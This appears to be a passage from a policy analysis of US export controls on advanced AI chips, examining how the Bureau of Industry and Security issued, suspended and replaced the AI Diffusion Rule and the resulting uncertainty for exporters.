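GAO sorted the complaints into ten categories, none of which is that BIS changes its technical limits too often. Companies would still complain about lost business, foreign competitors and overly broad controls if BIS never revised its rules. Complaints about clarity and complexity concern the wording. The complaints closest to a burden of revision are the expense of compliance and the lack of time to prepare. The companies GAO interviewed didn't agree on which problem was worst, and they had an interest in making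 every burden sound large. GAO also didn't assess whether the rules achieved their aims, so its report has no estimate of the benefits to compare with these burdens.

### What advance notice gives away

BIS told GAO that it issued the 2022 and 2023 rules as interim final rules partly to prevent stockpiling. Some companies GAO interviewed wanted BIS to go back to publishing proposed rules first, which would again create a risk of stockpiling for any chip already on sale.

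A limit that stays fixed has a similar drawback. BIS and an industry association told GAO that companies had redesigned chips to perform slightly below the limits. If BIS promised to leave a limit alone for three years, a chipmaker could spread the cost of such a design over three years of sales. The H20 had only about one year of sales before BIS intervened. A chipmaker that expects the same treatment has less reason to build a successor.

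BIS has tried a middle course between consulting the public and consulting no one. Before publishing the chip rules, it consulted its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, where engineers can point out a bad definition without alerting every foreign buyer. But the companies represented there learn more than their competitors do, and commenters still complained that BIS had consulted industry too little.

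BIS could still publish proposals for changes that carry no stockpiling risk, such as a clearer definition or a new exemption. It would also have to review the comments promptly. In October 2024, it was still reviewing some comments on the rules it had issued a year earlier.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains, the rule required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, and then sorted countries into three groups:

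- Buyers in 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could use a broad exception and faced almost no restrictions.
- China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under the existing strict controls.
- All other countries received quotas, with separate allowances for data-centre operators that met security standards.

The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, let each country in the quota group receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790,000,000 between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would refuse applications beyond that quota, but a country could double it by giving the US government certain assurances. A single buyer could also receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. For the first time, the rule also restricted exports of some AI models, covering the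 weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

BIS gave companies more notice than usual, with 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet some security requirements. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* described a "three-year roadmap" meant to give industry predictability. The rule set allowances for individual data-centre companies up to the end of 2027. But BIS declined to set country quotas for later years, and licences for the chips would generally last one year instead of the usual four. An operator planning a three-year project would have had to renew its licence twice.

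Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), published ten days after President Trump took office, predicted that the concerns behind the rule would also motivate the new administration, and advised companies to develop the procedures they would need to get licences. The advice was reasonable, but companies that followed it spent money on procedures for a system that never operated.

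Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that chipmakers including Nvidia had opposed the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a "much simpler rule", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Kharon reports that the department also objected that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections concerned trade, diplomacy and bureaucracy, and the new administration kept the rule's chip formula, which was already in use before the rule.

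### Eighteen months without enforcement

The Commerce Department published two versions of its May 2025 announcement, one describing the rule's rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated." The difference mattered because an agency has to issue another rule to remove a rule from the regulations, and BIS didn't do so until November 2026.

| Date | What happened | What exporters still couldn't know |
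|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS issued the rule | Whether the new administration would keep it |
| May 2025 | BIS stopped enforcing it and promised a replacement | What the replacement would require, and which older duties still applied |
| February and March 2026 | BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review, then withdrew it | What it contained and why BIS had withdrawn it |
| 12 May 2026 | GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect | Whether BIS could penalise past shipments |
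| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirmed that a licence duty from 2023 still applied | How BIS would treat companies that had assumed otherwise |
| November 2026 | BIS removed most of the rule | How BIS would treat data centres that had already rented chips to Chinese companies |

The failed replacement left almost no public record. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) noted that it was submitted on 26 February and withdrawn in mid-March. In its published agenda, the government had promised only a "more streamlined framework".

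The most serious confusion was about Chinese-owned companies outside China. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to send them advanced chips. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule made this rule part of a new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing.

Suppose an American distributor received an order in September 2025 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation after the H100, from the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The provision that had once required a licence for this sale no longer covered those chips, and the provision that now required one was part of the rule that BIS had said it would not enforce. The licence requirement for weaker chips had stayed in its original provision, so the distributor could be more certain whether it needed a licence for those than for the best chips on the market.

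BIS settled the question more than a year after its announcement. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that the licence duty predated the AI Diffusion Rule and had therefore continued to apply. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that the best American chips might have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia for almost a year. One supply-chain source thought the number could be in the hundreds of thousands, according to a Reuters report relayed in Newswav's *US govt plugs gap in advanced chip exports to Chinese entities*, but that is a single anonymous estimate. Distributors could hardly have been sure whether the policy had opened a gap, since Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying reporting by Bloomberg, found that officials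 themselves disagreed about it.

The guidance left other questions open. BIS allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using their chips until further notice but, as Baker McKenzie points out, didn't define the term. It also didn't settle whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent", which exporters had been asking since 2023. The answer would matter, for example, to a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Japanese company.

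### An unenforced rule that was still law

A GAO decision in May 2026 added a legal problem. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the department's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule under the act, because it suspended the Diffusion Rule for everyone. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO answered by citing the department's prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

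Law firms drew different conclusions from GAO's finding. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, because it remained in effect and BIS has five years to pursue a violation. On that basis, a company that shipped chips without a required licence in September 2025 could face a penalty until September 2030. Baker McKenzie thought the finding didn't change the position of companies that followed the pre-2025 rules. Both readings are defensible, and a cautious exporter would have had to pay to comply with both sets of rules.

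The November 2026 rule ended most of this uncertainty. According to Morrison Foerster, it removed the control on model weights and several licence exceptions, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips. The timing seems to have been political. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

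### Technology, policy and wording

BIS officials told GAO that they planned periodic updates to match advancing technology, respond to geopolitical changes and make the rules clearer. All three kinds of update create uncertainty for companies, but only the uncertainty from the first is a cost of keeping pace with hardware. Exporters would have faced the same uncertainty over the AI Diffusion Rule even if chips had stopped improving in January 2025.

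Officials sometimes describe a policy change as a response to technology. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, its head said that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. But the H200 had not changed since before President Trump announced the sales in December 2025. BIS also presented its November 2026 rule on rented chips as a response to an "evolving technological landscape". Cloud computing had grown, but BIS had been giving advice on it since 2009.

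The A800 and the H20 are better examples of revisions that hardware made necessary. Each chip's design took advantage of something the formula didn't measure, so a response would have been needed even with stable policy and careful wording. A critic of frequent revision should therefore accept changes like dropping the link test, and object mainly to the reversals over the H20 and the AI Diffusion Rule.

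An agency that often rewrites its rules has more chances to make mistakes, as BIS did in its foundry rule of January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule caused confusion partly because BIS had moved an existing duty while adding new ones. Fast updating therefore produces some unclear text, although BIS could avoid much of it by leaving old duties where they are.

### Projections, transition periods and minimum intervals

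Published projections are meant to let companies plan for changes that an agency expects. Erben and colleagues propose non-binding forecasts for the EU threshold, but the Commission hasn't tried them. The closest American attempt, BIS's three-year roadmap, failed after four months because a new administration rejected its goals, so it provides little evidence about how well projections handle advances in technology. One warning comes from the 2002 supercomputer limit, which officials based on an industry sales forecast that proved badly wrong.

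The AI Diffusion Rule's 120-day transition period spared companies the larger cost of starting to comply and then stopping, because most duties hadn't begun by 13 May 2025. The period was less useful for improving the rule, since comments were due on 15 May, the day most duties would have begun. Any flaw reported that day would have taken effect before BIS could fix it.

The delay also left room for stockpiling. Suppose buyers in Malaysia, which had no such licence requirement before the rule, were importing the equivalent of 10,000 H100s a month. In four months they could have bought 40,000, or four-fifths of the country's three-year quota. BIS tried to limit this by saying that exports would count from 1 January, but the regulation added up only the chips that BIS had licensed. Chips that needed no licence before 15 May might therefore not have counted.

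BIS could use a different kind of transition, in which a duty applies at once but penalties come later. GAO's decision describes a twelve-month period when the Education Department didn't report missed student loan payments to credit bureaus, though borrowers still owed the money. GAO had found that this did not need to go to Congress, because the underlying duty remained. A similar grace period for new chip definitions would give exporters time to correct honest mistakes without making an unlicensed shipment legal.

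A minimum interval between changes would guarantee companies a period of stability, but BIS has never tried one. If Congress had allowed BIS to change the 4,800 threshold only once a year, that restriction would have had no effect, since BIS hasn't changed that number. If the one-year interval had covered the whole chip entry, BIS could still have made its 2023 revision, which took effect 13 months after the first version. But an interval covering all changes would have delayed responses to evasion, such as the foundry rule, which took effect three days after the AI Diffusion Rule. An interval would therefore need an exception for evasion, and BIS could probably fit most of its changes into that exception.

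Another option is to fix a principle and let the numbers change with the industry. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule let a trusted data-centre company place up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country outside the partner group. A company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have placed 70,000 in Brazil, and 140,000 once it had doubled its computing power, without any change to the rule. The quota for countries, by contrast, was a fixed amount of computing power.

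The control on model weights worked in a similar way. It exempted any model trained with fewer operations than developers would need to match the best published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, an unpublished model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, despite exceeding the basic threshold of 10^26. A developer who was unsure could ask BIS to confirm that its model was exempt. The exemption limit would have moved with the state of the art, but each developer's duties would have depended partly on what its competitors published.

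BIS removed the model-weight control before enforcing it, so nobody knows whether exporters would have found a changing number workable. The most similar rule now in force is BIS's cap on H200 exports, which is also a share rather than a fixed number.

BIS could have avoided the confusion over Chinese subsidiaries without any of these mechanisms. Its May 2026 guidance is about a page long, and its main point is that the 2023 duty still applied. BIS could have said so in its announcement a year earlier without delaying any revision or warning buyers of a new restriction.
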